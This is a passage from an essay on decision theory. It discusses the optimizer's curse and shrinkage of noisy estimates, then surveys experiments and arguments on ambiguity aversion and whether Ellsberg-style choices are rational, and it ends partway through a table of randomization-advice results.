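An agent whose perception is already biased in a useful direction might also correct for noise without applying any rule when it chooses. Steiner and Stewart (2014) derive such a bias in *Perceiving Prospects Properly*. Perception that is noisy but accurate on average leads to a form of the optimizer's curse, which they liken to the winner's curse. In their model, the best perception is distorted to offset this curse. The distortions include overweighting small probabilities and, in the 2014 version, status quo bias.

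This is about as direct a defence of status quo preference as the literature contains, but status quo bias no longer appears in the abstract of the journal version, *Perceiving Prospects Properly* (Steiner and Stewart, 2016). The abstract names only the overweighting of small probabilities and the matching underweighting of large ones as the correction.

Steiner's later paper with Olivier Gossner, *Optimal Illusion of Control and Related Perception Biases* (2016), is a reason not to generalise too quickly. In their model, the best perception is overconfident and, under some further conditions, optimistic. An agent learns the probability $p$ that it is talented, stores a number in memory, and later recalls that number with a random error and acts on what it recalls. Talented agents have more control over their results, so their choices matter more, and the agent does best to store a number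 higher than $p$.

The argument turns on ties. Misremembering a probability costs nothing unless it changes the choice, and it changes the choice only if two options would be equally attractive at some probability between the true one and the recalled one. If such ties are rarer above $p$ than below it, errors upwards are cheaper, and the agent should lean that way. Gossner and Steiner (2018), in *On the Cost of Misperception*, give the average loss from mistaking $p$ for $q$ as

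$$L(p,q)=\int_p^q v''(s)\,(s-p)\,ds,$$

where $v(s)$ is the average payoff of an agent that correctly believes the probability is $s$. The second derivative $v''(s)$ is large where ties are common and the choice between the tied options matters a lot.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses between two lotteries, each with one prize if an event happens and another if it doesn't. All four prizes are independent draws from the same normal distribution. Ties between the lotteries are then most common when the event has a probability of 1/2, so the agent should exaggerate its confidence by shifting its probability estimate away from 1/2. By the formula, mistaking a probability of 0.7 for 0.6 causes a loss about 30% larger than mistaking it for 0.8.

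These results conflict less than they seem to. In Steiner and Stewart's model, as Gossner and Steiner describe it, the misperceived probability affects a lottery that competes with a fixed outside option. In Gossner and Steiner's 2016 model, it affects the payoffs of all the options. A choice between something unfamiliar and a known default looks more like the first case, so Steiner and Stewart's result is more relevant to status quo preference. But Gossner and Steiner show that an agent can't determine which way to adjust its choices for noise without knowing something about the choices it will face.

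### Learning the penalty from past disappointments

An organisation that doesn't know how much to subtract might look at its records. If past projects fell short of their estimates by 10% on average, it can cut new estimates by 10%. Planners call this reference class forecasting, and the UK Department for Transport has used it for the cost and duration of large schemes. Antler and Bachi (2026), in *Naive calibration*, show how the method can go wrong even with unlimited data.

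In the main example, an entrepreneur sees a stream of proposals, each with revenue equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The estimate equals the true revenue with probability $p$ and is otherwise an unrelated random number between 0 and 1, so estimates are unbiased across all proposals. But the entrepreneur only learns the revenue of projects that went ahead. Those are the ones with high estimates, which tend to be too high.

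Say a project costs 0.4 and $p$ is 0.6. An entrepreneur who takes estimates at face value accepts anything above 0.4, and finds that accepted projects fall short of their estimates by 0.08 on average. The entrepreneur then subtracts 0.08 from every estimate, which raises the cutoff to 0.48. The projects accepted under this cutoff have higher estimates and fall short by more, 0.096, so the cutoff rises again, eventually settling at 0.5. In general, the final cutoff for a project costing $c$ is $2c/(1+p)$. The step-by-step version comes from *Naive Calibration*, a draft by Antler and Bachi (2022).

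A Bayesian would accept any proposal with an estimate above 0.33. The average proposal is worth 0.5, more than it costs, so one with a middling estimate is still worth accepting. The face-value cutoff of 0.4 was already too strict, and the correction raised it further.

Antler and Bachi keep the cost below 0.5 in this example. If the same calculation is run with a cost of 0.7, so that the average proposal loses money, the entrepreneur's correction looks much better:

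| Rule | Cutoff (cost 0.4) | Profit per proposal seen | Cutoff (cost 0.7) | Profit per proposal seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face value | 0.40 | 0.132 | 0.70 | 0.003 |
| Subtract the average shortfall | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.0078 |
| Bayesian | 0.33 | 0.133 | 0.83 | 0.0083 |

The correction still overshoots, but it captures nearly all of the possible profit, compared with barely a third for the face-value rule. The pattern is the same with the ideal penalty. Declining a project is the familiar option here, and a flat deduction helps when declining is better than accepting the average project.

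The overshoot arises because the entrepreneur lumps all accepted projects together. The shortfall is largest for the highest estimates, where the decision was never in doubt, and smallest near the cutoff, where a correction could change the decision. Antler and Bachi contrast this with Compte and Postlewaite's approach, in which the agent keeps whichever rule earns the most. An entrepreneur who compared profits would notice that the original cutoff of 0.4 earned more than 0.5. The entrepreneur in the example compares forecasts with results instead, and so learns how much disappointment to expect but not which cutoff is more profitable.

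### Doing without a prior

A common argument for crude caution is that the proper correction isn't available. Christian Smith, a former research analyst at GiveWell, makes this case about charity in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). (A wrong-way reduction replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve.) Smith accepts that the optimizer's curse is a serious problem when estimates are uncertain, but thinks the Bayesian remedy is often unrealistic because in many situations any particular prior is very hard to defend.

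Smith's example is mass deworming in places where nearly all infections are light and cause few measurable symptoms. The case for it relies on extrapolating from a study in a place with much heavier infections and additional kinds of worm. GiveWell's analysts discounted for this, but Smith doubts that anyone can make such discounts reliably. Smith would favour projects that look good under several models and distrust those that look good under only one. Karnofsky objected to explicit adjustments on similar grounds in 2011.

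One commenter on Smith's post replied that if a particular prior is hard to defend, it is also hard to attack, and asked how anyone could adjust for the curse without using probabilities at least implicitly. The commenter added that the curse also applies to Smith's alternative, since an agent that picks the project favoured by the most models will tend to pick one whose count is inflated by luck. Learning more or using several models would also be good advice even for a group that assessed projects at random and so avoided the curse. Smith conceded that these approaches were only partial solutions, but maintained that some uncertainty can't be put into precise probabilities.

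Compte and Postlewaite make a sharper objection, that someone guessing the number of coins in a jar, or the oil in a field, may have no idea what a normal answer would be, and so have nothing to shrink their estimate towards. They also point out that the Bayesian model oddly predicts that people's answers should converge when they have less time to look at the jar, because noisier estimates should make each person rely more on the shared prior. One would expect hurried guesses to be more scattered. Adding uncertainty about the prior mean doesn't help much, because the agent then has to know how uncertain that mean is. In *Ignorance and Uncertainty* (2019), they use this objection to motivate a general method in which agents compare only a limited set of strategies.

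A penalty also needs a prior, which weakens this as an argument for one. In the running example, the penalty's sign depends on whether the familiar option is above or below 50. An agent that always subtracts something from its estimates of unfamiliar options in effect assumes that its familiar option is better than the typical alternative, or that it has many unfamiliar options to choose from. That may be true, but it is a belief about what options are worth, and it could be wrong.

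A rough prior can also be good enough. Suppose again that there is one familiar and one unfamiliar option, but the agent shrinks both estimates towards the wrong mean. It still does better than an agent that takes them at face value as long as its guess is within about 9.5 points of the true mean of 50, almost a full standard deviation of the true values. With a guess of 55, it gets 54.3 on average, compared with 54.5 for the right mean and 53.9 at face value. Being unable to defend an exact prior is therefore a weak reason to give up on shrinkage when the agent knows roughly what such options tend to be worth.

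A penalty is harder to justify for the oil field. If an agent represents its ignorance there with a very wide prior, the corrected estimate is close to the original one, so the optimizer's curse gives the agent hardly any reason to subtract anything. Christian Smith would say that a wide prior misdescribes that sort of ignorance. If so, the penalty needs a justification other than Bayesian correction, such as risk aversion or a track record showing that the cautious rule improves results.

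## What experiments on ambiguity show about shrinkage

If people avoid ambiguous bets because they shrink their estimates of the odds, they should sometimes prefer ambiguous bets. Shrinkage pulls high estimates down and low estimates up, so it makes an ambiguous bet less attractive when the odds look good and more attractive when they look bad. Someone who dislikes not knowing the odds will avoid the ambiguous bet in both cases.

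### What shrinkage predicts

Suppose a person estimates the probability of winning an unclear bet from its description, then shrinks that estimate towards a default, the probability they would assume if they knew nothing about the bet. If a bet can only win or lose, 50% is an obvious default. Shrinking the estimate a fifth of the way to 50% makes an unclear 90% chance feel like 82% and an unclear 10% chance feel like 18%. Known odds contain no noise, so the person doesn't shrink them.

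This person prefers known odds when a gain is likely and unknown odds when it is unlikely. The preferences reverse for losses, because an unclear 10% chance of losing money also feels like 18%. More noise should strengthen all these preferences.

Shrinking estimates towards 50% predicts no preference between known and unknown odds when the probability is already 50%, as in Ellsberg's two-urn problem. It can't produce his paradox at other probabilities either, because the estimates for an event and its opposite still sum to 100%. If red moves from 70% to 66%, black moves from 30% to 34%. So when someone prefers known odds both for an event and for its opposite, something other than this kind of shrinkage must be involved.

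### Likely and unlikely gains and losses

Many experimenters have found roughly the pattern that shrinkage predicts. People tend to avoid ambiguity for likely gains and unlikely losses, and to seek it for unlikely gains and likely losses. In *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception* (2015), Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann drew this fourfold pattern largely from Trautmann and van de Kuilen's survey of the field, *Ambiguity attitudes* (2015). Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, found it in bets on stock indices.

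Earlier experimenters had used different methods for different parts of the pattern, so Kocher and colleagues tested all four parts with the same method. Each participant first picked a personal colour, so nobody could suspect the experimenters of filling the ambiguous bag against them. They then chose between that bag, where they would gain or lose €20 if their colour came up, and a bag with known contents and a matching probability. The probability was 50% with two possible colours and 10% with ten. Afterwards, participants compared the ambiguous bag with each of nine known bags to measure how strong their preference was.

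| Bet | Chose the ambiguous bag | Close to neutral on the list | Chose the ambiguous bag, excluding neutrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of gaining €20 | 39% | 63% | 15% |
| 10% chance of gaining €20 | 58% | 70% | 71% |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 48% | 78% | 65% |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63% | 67% | 28% |

The last column shows the fourfold pattern, but each figure in it comes from only 17 to 26 people. In the full sample, most people facing an unlikely loss chose the ambiguous bag, although under shrinkage they should have avoided it. We can infer from the figures that 39 of the 48 "neutral" people in that group chose it, which is a high share if they were really indifferent.

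The list alone could also have produced a fourfold pattern. The matching probability came sixth of nine for the 50% bets and fourth for the 10% bets, so anyone who tended to switch near the middle would look ambiguity averse for the 50% gain and ambiguity seeking for the 10% gain, and the reverse for losses. Kocher and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely because the direct choices, which came before the list, show the same pattern.

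Shrinkage fits all four figures in the last column if the default is between 10% and 50%. That is a strange default for a bag with two colours, since their probabilities can't both be below 50%. With ten colours, the obvious default is 10% for each, and then shrinkage predicts indifference. So even the favourable results fit shrinkage only if people use a default other than the obvious one for each bag.

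### Noise in thinking about odds

Noise can also come from a person's own thinking. Someone who knows that a bet has a 75% chance of paying $20 may still be unsure what it is worth to them. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Choice under Risk*, a lecture on work partly done with Khaw and Li, Woodford (2025) argues that noisy mental representations of gambles can explain why people aren't close to risk-neutral even when the stakes are small. *Noisy Cognition and Response Biases*, another Woodford lecture from 2025, explains that the best inference from a noisy representation is generally wrong on average for a given gamble. The corrected estimates of the unfamiliar options above differed from their true values on average for the same reason.

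Most models of choice are deterministic, so economists add a separate account of errors to explain inconsistent choices. Vieider (2024), in *Decisions Under Uncertainty as Bayesian Inference on Choice Options*, calls this combination arbitrary and builds noise into how people represent the options.

Enke and Graeber's *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2019) reports the most direct test of shrinkage, a set of online experiments with 2,800 people. After valuing a lottery, participants used a slider to show the range in which they were certain its value to them lay. About half the time, this range was wider than the $1 interval their choices had identified. The less certain people were, the more they behaved as if every probability were close to 50%.

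Enke and Graeber then made some lotteries harder to think about. A participant might face an unknown chance of winning between 0 and 20% instead of a stated 10% chance. Participants became less certain of their valuations, and their choices responded less to the odds. As a result, they acted as if they liked ambiguity for unlikely gains and likely losses.

Changing the default also had the predicted effect. Enke and Graeber described some of the same lotteries as having ten possible states instead of two, without changing the payoffs, so that spreading belief evenly would give each state a 10% probability. People then valued the lotteries as if winning were less likely, and the shift was larger among those who were less certain. Random mistakes would not produce this pattern, so it is good evidence that people move towards a default.

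The experiments are weaker evidence that shifting estimates toward a 50% default helps people. That default is a poor prior for a bet whose probability can't exceed 20%. The same compression also appeared in lotteries where a first random draw set the probability of winning, even though participants had all the information they needed to calculate the odds. People may be applying a habit that works elsewhere, but it made their valuations worse in these tasks.

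Adding noise doesn't always strengthen ambiguity attitudes. Dominiak and Duersch (2024) gave people a memory task to do while they chose between bets. The task affected some decisions about risky outcomes but didn't change ambiguity attitudes. On a simple noise account, it should have increased both ambiguity aversion and ambiguity seeking. But an Ellsberg urn may be so easy to picture that a memory task adds little noise to people's estimates.

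*Risk Perception* (Netzer, Robson and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which a person's estimates can remain biased even when the noise has almost vanished. This can happen if the person lumps together possibilities that pay different amounts, such as minor damage to a suitcase and its complete loss. More thought would help only if it led them to separate those possibilities.

In a 2025 version of their work on how people undervalue complex options, de Clippel and colleagues test more directly whether noise or caution explains the effect. People who were more ambiguity-averse in Ellsberg's problem undervalued complex options more. De Clippel and colleagues also reanalysed Enke and Graeber's published data and found that less certain people gave lotteries substantially lower values overall, as well as responding less to the odds. Shrinking the odds towards 50% should raise the value of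 an unlikely gain, so the general drop in value suggests that people separately dislike bets they find hard to assess.

### Competence and blame

In 1991 Heath and Tversky asked whether people dislike ambiguity in general or only when they feel ignorant. Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum (2021), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty*, describe one of Heath and Tversky's studies, which recruited students who knew a lot about either football or politics but little about the other. A student who judged that a football team had a 70% chance of winning, for example, then chose between betting on the team and betting on a draw from an urn with 70 winning chips out of 100. Football experts preferred to bet on their own predictions about football but preferred the urn for politics, while politics experts did the opposite.

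Shrinkage can explain why students preferred the urn to a bet on a subject they knew little about, at least for likely events. It can't explain why experts preferred to bet on their own predictions. An expert's estimate of 70% might need very little correction, but that would make the bet at most as good as a known 70% chance. Heath and Tversky thought that people care about credit and blame, so they enjoy winning through knowledge and are embarrassed to lose through ignorance.

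Fox and Tversky found in 1995 that ambiguity aversion also depends on comparison. It was strong when the same people evaluated a clear bet and a vague one together, but it weakened or disappeared when separate groups each evaluated one of them. The vague bet was equally vague in both cases, so shrinkage doesn't explain the difference. Chow and Sarin obtained a similar result with apples. People would pay more to bet on which of two apples had more seeds when nobody had cut them open than when someone else had already counted the seeds, even though the bettors knew the same amount either way.

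*Information gaps for risk and ambiguity*, by Golman, Gurney and Loewenstein, attributes most ambiguity aversion to the discomfort of thinking about unanswered questions. Putting a vague urn beside a clear one presumably makes the unanswered question harder to ignore.

Fox and colleagues propose that people mainly dislike betting on things they don't know but somebody could, and mind randomness much less. To test this, they added a third bet to Ellsberg's two. Participants could bet on a draw from a 50:50 bag, a draw from a bag with an unknown mix, or which colour was in the majority in the unknown bag. The majority colour is already settled, so a wrong guess about it always loses, whereas a bet on a single draw can still win by luck even if the guess about the mix is wrong.

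In an online study of 200 people, 71% preferred the 50:50 bag to a draw from the unknown bag. Among the 113 who preferred the 50:50 bag to both other bets, 65% preferred the unknown draw to the majority bet. In a repeat with 567 German students and real prizes, the figure was 56%. By symmetry, all three bets have a 50% chance of winning, so shrinkage predicts no preference among them.

In a study using an upcoming football match between Cologne and Augsburg, 721 residents of Münster chose between betting that Cologne would win and betting that bookmakers currently favoured Cologne. They then chose between betting that Cologne would not win and betting that bookmakers did not currently favour Cologne. Anyone maximizing expected utility should bet on the match once and on the bookmakers once, unless the two bets seem equally good. Only 42% did so. Of the others, 68% bet on the match both times,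 and people who felt they knew less about the match were more likely to do this.

Some people even accepted worse odds to avoid relying on their own knowledge. Fox and colleagues asked 132 students which of two German states was larger, then let them choose between two prizes. One paid €100 for a correct answer. The other gave a 90% chance of €100 for a correct answer and a 10% chance for a wrong one. For someone with confidence $q$ in their answer, the second prize has a winning probability of

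$$0.9q+0.1(1-q)=0.1+0.8q,$$

which is lower than $q$ whenever $q$ is above 50%. Someone who is 65% sure cuts their chance to 62%. Even so, 55% of students with a hard question and 36% of those with an easy one chose the second prize.

The second prize moves the odds a fifth of the way towards 50%, as shrinkage would move an estimate. But even a person who had already shrunk their confidence towards 50% would have no reason to choose it. It would improve their odds only if they believed their answer was more likely wrong than right, and then they should have given the other answer.

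### Compound lotteries and a new Ellsberg problem

Halevy (2007) suggested a different explanation for Ellsberg's choices. A bet on the unknown urn resembles a compound lottery, in which one random process picks the contents of the urn and another picks the ball. According to Fox and colleagues, Halevy found that people who were neutral about ambiguity also tended to value compound lotteries correctly when they knew the odds at every stage. Many of the people who were not neutral may therefore have trouble with two-stage bets in general.

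Later studies differ on how strong the link is. Dean and Ortoleva found it particularly strong in *Is it All Connected?*, while Abdellaoui and colleagues found a much weaker one in 2015. A dislike of extra stages also cannot explain why most of Fox and colleagues' ambiguity-averse participants preferred a draw from the unknown bag to the majority bet, because the majority bet has only one stage.

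Shrinkage towards 50% gives no reason to undervalue a two-stage lottery with an overall probability of 50%. If Halevy is right, the preference for known odds in the two-urn problem has more to do with difficulty than with missing information.

Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (*An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, 2023) found a version of the Ellsberg problem that most of the theories designed to explain the original can't explain. One urn held 49 white and 51 red balls, and the other held 100 green and yellow balls in an unknown mix. Participants could bet on white, green or yellow, and a winning bet paid $10. They would see two sample draws from the unknown urn, but had to say beforehand which bet they wanted after each possible sample.

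Suppose a participant plans to bet on white whenever the sample contains one ball of each colour. That gives them a 49% chance of winning in those cases. They could instead bet on green if the green ball came first and on yellow if the yellow ball came first. The two orders are equally likely whatever the urn contains, so if a fraction $\omega$ of the balls are green, the chance of winning is

$$\tfrac12\,\omega+\tfrac12\,(1-\omega)=\tfrac12.$$

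This plan is better for every mix that could produce such a sample, and it has no ambiguity. The maxmin rule would therefore reject the plan to bet on white, as would any other model that never selects a plan when another is better in every case. Yet 18 of the 27 participants chose a plan that such models rule out. With only 27 participants, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 46% to 83%.

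The most common plan, chosen by 13 people, was to bet on white after a mixed sample and on the colour drawn after a matching one, so these people did learn from the draws. After a mixed sample, shrinkage would leave the estimated chance of green at about 50%, which is still better than 49% for white. Kuzmics and colleagues think the same motive drives these choices and the ones in Ellsberg's original problem. As evidence, 15 of the 17 people who bet on white after both mixed samples said they would also have done so without any sample.

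### How much shrinkage can account for

l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2018), in *Off the Charts*, measured ambiguity attitudes among 2,939 students in 30 countries. Students put a cash value on bets with known odds and on matching bets with unknown odds. The difference between the two values, as a share of the prize, is the ambiguity premium. A premium of 10 points means that the student would give up about 10 percentage points of the chance of winning to know the odds.

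For gains, the average premium was positive in every country. It averaged 8.3 points overall and rose with the probability of winning. For losses it was 3.4 points and fell as the probability of losing rose. The straight lines that l'Haridon and colleagues fitted to their data imply the following premiums:

| Probability of the gain or loss | Premium for gains | Premium for losses |
|---|---|---|
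| 1/8 | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| 1/2 | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| 7/8 | 14.6 | −0.2 |

Shrinkage towards 50% predicts the slopes, but it also predicts no ambiguity aversion in the middle row of the table. At a probability of 1/8, it predicts that students will seek ambiguity for gains by about 6 points, but they avoided it by 2. To match the table, we have to add a constant dislike of ambiguity of 8.3 points for gains and 3.4 for losses. For gains, that constant is larger than the effect of shrinkage at every probability tested.

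A pessimistic default would fit the same lines without a separate dislike. The default would be almost no chance of winning for gains and about an 85% chance of losing for losses. It might be a sensible prior for someone who expects vague offers to be bad ones, but it can't be a consistent belief about an urn on which the person may bet either way. (The students couldn't choose their winning numbers, so they had some reason for suspicion, although letting people choose made no difference in a pilot.)

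The premiums behind these averages were also inconsistent. About 84% of their variation remained after accounting for differences between countries and between students. For gains, the best model based on differences between the bets explained only 19% of this remainder, compared with 73% when l'Haridon and colleagues used a similar model for bets with known odds. Some of the noise may arise because each premium is the difference between two imprecise valuations. Experiments with abstract urns may also exaggerate people's attitudes to ambiguity, since *The Rich Domain of Ambiguity Explored* found attitudes closer to neutral for naturally uncertain events.

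Shrinkage best explains why people respond weakly to changes in unclear odds, especially since Enke and Graeber could shift valuations by changing the default. It doesn't explain why people prefer known odds at 50%, accept worse odds to avoid relying on a guess, or bet on white after a mixed sample. A dislike of betting on one's own ignorance fits those choices better. Neither shrinkage nor this dislike explains why Heath and Tversky's experts preferred their own predictions to an urn with the same odds, or why most of Kocher and colleagues' participants chose the ambiguous bag when they faced an unlikely loss.

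## Whether Ellsberg's choices can be rational

Noisy estimates can't directly explain why people avoid Ellsberg's unknown urn. Someone facing the urn has no evidence about either colour and may bet on whichever they like, so there is no inflated estimate to correct. At most, noise could explain the choice indirectly, if people are following a habit that works well elsewhere, as Compte and Postlewaite suggest. Avoiding the urn would then be an understandable mistake.

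Many economists who model ambiguity aversion believe that Ellsberg's choices are a reasonable response to missing information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that they aren't. They think preferring known odds leads to absurd behaviour when a person makes several decisions and learns something in between, even if it looks sensible in a single bet.

### Refusing free information

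*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008), an earlier draft of the article, includes an example that is easy to adapt to Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones. As before, the agent follows the maxmin rule and treats every split of the 60 balls as possible. If the prize is $10 and the agent values money in proportion to the amount, bet D (black or yellow) is worth $6.67 and bet C (red or yellow) is worth $3.33.

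Now suppose someone draws the ball and offers to tell the agent, before it chooses, whether the ball is yellow. If it is yellow, both bets pay. If it isn't, the ball is one of the 30 red ones or one of the 0 to 60 black ones.

| Bet | Worst case before looking | Worst case after learning "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| C (red or yellow) | no yellow balls: $3.33 | 60 black balls: $3.33 |
| D (black or yellow) | same for every split: $6.67 | no black balls: $0 |

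After learning that the ball isn't yellow, the agent will want C. If it foresees this, it knows that it will end up with C, which it now values at $3.33, if it looks, but can have D if it doesn't. So it turns down the free information, and would even pay up to $3.33 to avoid it.

An agent that doesn't foresee the switch might pay a small fee for the chance to choose D later, then switch to C, which it could have had without the fee. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, accepts that this is irrational, because the agent ends up poorer whatever the colour of the ball.

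But Siniscalchi defends the agent that refuses to look. Looking gives the agent information, but it also postpones the choice between C and D until after the agent's preferences have changed. The agent objects only to the postponement. If it could commit to a plan in advance, it would never have a reason to refuse information, since it could always commit to ignoring what it learned.

Siniscalchi makes the point clearer by changing the example so that the information is useful. Without looking, the agent can now bet only on "red or yellow", worth $3.33, or on black alone, worth nothing. If it looks, it can plan to bet on yellow when the ball is yellow and on black otherwise. This plan amounts to bet D, so an agent that could bind itself would pay up to $3.33 to look. Without a way to bind itself, it would bet on red after learning that the ball wasn't yellow, so it would gain nothing by looking.

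Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated this kind of answer. They agree that a smoker can sensibly throw away a packet of cigarettes, because nobody can reason away a craving. But they consider the set of probabilities in the maxmin rule a tool that the agent made and can replace if it leads to bad choices. Siniscalchi replies that if someone has thought about their preferences and still holds them, calling those preferences embarrassing only expresses the critic's own taste.

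Siniscalchi is right that this agent doesn't dislike information as such, but its inconsistency still costs it money. If black and yellow are equally common across urns of this kind, C and D both win two-thirds of the time. The agent may have a coherent reason to pay $3.33 to avoid looking, but on average it gets nothing for the money.

### Sunk costs and selective beliefs

An agent could avoid the problem by always sticking to its original plan, but then money it has already spent may affect its later choices. Suppose it can pay $3 in advance to receive $10 if the ball is yellow. It then learns whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, bets on red or black for a $10 prize.

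| Plan | Worst-case value |
|---|---|
| Keep the $3, then bet on red | $3.33 |
| Keep the $3, then bet on black | $0 |
| Pay the $3, then bet on red | $0.33 |
| Pay the $3, then bet on black | $3.67 |

The best plan is to pay and then bet on black, but at a price of $4 it is to keep the money and bet on red. So once the agent knows the ball isn't yellow, it bets on black if it paid and on red if it didn't, even though the two situations now differ only in what it has already spent.

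Betting on black originally made sense because black and yellow together cover exactly 60 balls, however they are split. Once the agent learns the ball isn't yellow, that advantage is gone. To justify sticking to the plan, it has to change its beliefs. Under a rule proposed by Hanany and Klibanoff, it drops the probabilities that would make it change its mind. Here, it would have to stop considering urns with fewer than 15 black balls. Nothing it has learned rules out those urns, and an agent that hadn't paid would still consider them possible.

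Siniscalchi replies that the rule isn't inconsistent, because its whole purpose is to let earlier plans affect later beliefs, but shares some of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's misgivings about it. The title of the reply refers to a three-way trade-off. A theory can't fully allow every kind of attitude to ambiguity, make choices depend only on what may still happen, and ensure that agents carry out their plans, all at once.

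This limits the original charge, because no agent has to make both mistakes. An agent that keeps to its plans can safely accept information, and one that ignores the past won't respond to sunk costs. But an agent with the usual Ellsberg preferences must have one of the two problems, while an agent that satisfies Savage's axioms has neither. Epstein and Schneider's approach applies only to kinds of information that don't cause reversals, such as learning whether the ball is red. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that it offers no guidance for someone who learns that the ball isn't yellow.

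### When no probability is easy to justify

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, defend ambiguity aversion with the hypothetical case of a health official deciding whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine would prevent deaths from a virus but might also cause some, and nobody knows the probabilities. The official could satisfy Savage's axioms by making up probabilities and acting on them, but Gilboa and colleagues don't consider that rational, because they think beliefs should be supported by reasons as well as consistent with one another.

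They suggest that the official could follow a default, such as common medical practice, or use a worst-case rule. The worst-case rule needn't favour going without the vaccine, since the virus could also turn out to be deadlier than expected. They accept that neither solution is perfect, because relying on a default permits what people usually call status quo bias, and the worst-case rule violates the sure-thing principle. They think that sometimes no choice is perfectly rational.

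Their argument works better for vaccines than for urns. As Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1961, someone facing the unknown urn can hedge by flipping a fair coin to choose a colour, and so has a good reason to treat the urn as a 50% chance. The official has no comparable hedge for the vaccine.

### Opponents who know more

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's explanation for why people avoid the urn is that, outside the laboratory, the person offering a bet often knows the odds better or can change them. A used-car dealer, for example, usually knows more about the car than the buyer. Roger Myerson, whom they quote, observed that people usually offer bets only when they have some special information or belief. Suppose every chance of winning from 0 to 100% is equally likely, but someone offers you the bet only when they know your chance is below 50%. When they offer it, your average chance is 25%.

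Caution about unknown odds is then rational even if the bettor's estimates contain no noise. This explanation also lets us identify when caution is a mistake, which we couldn't do if people simply preferred known odds. Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe the economist Richard Zeckhauser's view that investors are too bold when the other side knows more and too timid when both sides are equally ignorant.

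Suspicion doesn't make the usual choice in Ellsberg's problem rational, though. Even if a hostile experimenter has filled the urn, a bettor who secretly flips a coin to choose a colour still has a 50% chance of winning. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept this and conclude that people are misapplying a useful habit.

In *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, Chen tested the explanation by having participants fill one another's urns. Each person chose one of two symbols to put in everyone else's urn, a choice that did not affect their own earnings. They could then bet on a fair coin or on a symbol from their own urn. In one session of 30 people, with a €4 prize, 63% bet on the urn. In a similar experiment with 418 people in Zurich, where the symbol the majority chose won, more people bet on the unknown outcome than on the coin in 14 of 16 sessions.

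This design lets people form the estimates that Ellsberg's bettors lack, because they can guess which symbol others will prefer. In the session of 30, 60% had chosen the same symbol, and about two-thirds of those who bet on the urn bet on that symbol, which gave them a chance of winning close to 60%, better than the coin's. Chen recognises that some ambiguity aversion may have remained but been outweighed by the expectation of better odds.

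Other attempts to remove the opponent have given mixed results. Chen reports that Li and colleagues also had participants fill the urn and found no ambiguity aversion. Oechssler and Roomets filled their urn by dropping balls through a box of nails, which volunteers had hammered in without knowing why. Most people still preferred known odds, about as often as in ordinary experiments. Chen suspects that telling them the box was meant to be unpredictable put some of them off. If Oechssler and Roomets's result holds, suspicion of an opponent can't be the whole explanation, and people may also have a more general habit of avoiding anything vague.

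Halevy and Feltkamp suggested that people may be misapplying another useful habit, one suited to repeated draws. Suppose a bet pays $100 for each ball of your chosen colour in two draws, with the first ball replaced. With a 50:50 urn, you have a 25% chance of winning nothing, a 50% chance of $100 and a 25% chance of $200. If the unknown urn is equally likely to be all red or all black, you have a 50% chance of nothing and a 50% chance of $200. The average payout is the same but the risk is greater, so a risk-averse person should prefer the known urn. With only one draw, both urns give a 50% chance of $100, so this reason no longer applies.

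### Protecting a reputation

People may also avoid unknown odds because they don't want others to find out how good their judgement is. Rasmusen (2010), in *Career Concerns and Ambiguity Aversion*, gives the example of a doctor choosing between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that works either 30% or 70% of the time. Talented doctors correctly judge which rate applies 90% of the time, and untalented ones 60%. Half of all doctors are talented, but nobody, including the doctor, knows whether this one is.

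A doctor who thinks the new treatment is the good one should give it a 60% chance of success. Suppose the old treatment has the same chance. If the doctor uses the old one, observers learn nothing and still think there is a 50% chance that the doctor is talented. If the doctor uses the new one, their estimate rises to 55% after a success and falls to 42.5% after a failure. The estimate still averages 50%, but a doctor who minds losing reputation more than they enjoy gaining it will choose the old treatment. The reputational risk is greater if everyone later learns the new treatment's true success rate, because the estimate then moves to 60% or 20%.

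In this example the motive is weak. If the doctor's utility is the square root of the perceived chance of being talented, using the new treatment is as bad as a guaranteed drop in that chance from 50% to 49.8%, or to 48% if the true success rate becomes known. That could settle a close decision, but it wouldn't justify choosing a much worse treatment.

The caution also serves the doctor rather than the employer. Rasmusen argues that an employer should reward people for trying methods with unknown odds, both to find the best method and to learn who has good judgement. Doctors who already know they are talented want to show it, so they should prefer the new treatment. Rasmusen suggests that this may explain why Heath and Tversky's experts liked betting on their own predictions. It fits Ellsberg's urn less well, because a guess between red and black reveals nothing about anyone's ability.

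### What people choose after an explanation

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, call a decision subjectively rational if nobody can convince the decision-maker that it is wrong. Al-Najjar and Weinstein apply a similar test, and Siniscalchi accepts it, but they disagree about whether Ellsberg's bettors would pass.

Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, tested this on students in California. They offered the same bets as in their other Ellsberg experiment, on white (a 49% chance) or on green or yellow (an unknown mix), but without sample draws. Some participants could also let a coin flip choose between green and yellow, which gives a 50% chance of winning and so beats white whatever the mix. Before choosing, some watched a video explaining this. Others watched a video explaining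 that neither heads nor tails leads to a bet with a known chance, and others watched both. In the groups without the coin option, the videos were about an imaginary coin.

| Videos watched | Chose white, no coin option | Chose white, coin option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 37% |
| For the coin flip | 27% | 29% |
| Against the coin flip | not tested | 41% |
| Both | 58% | 23% |

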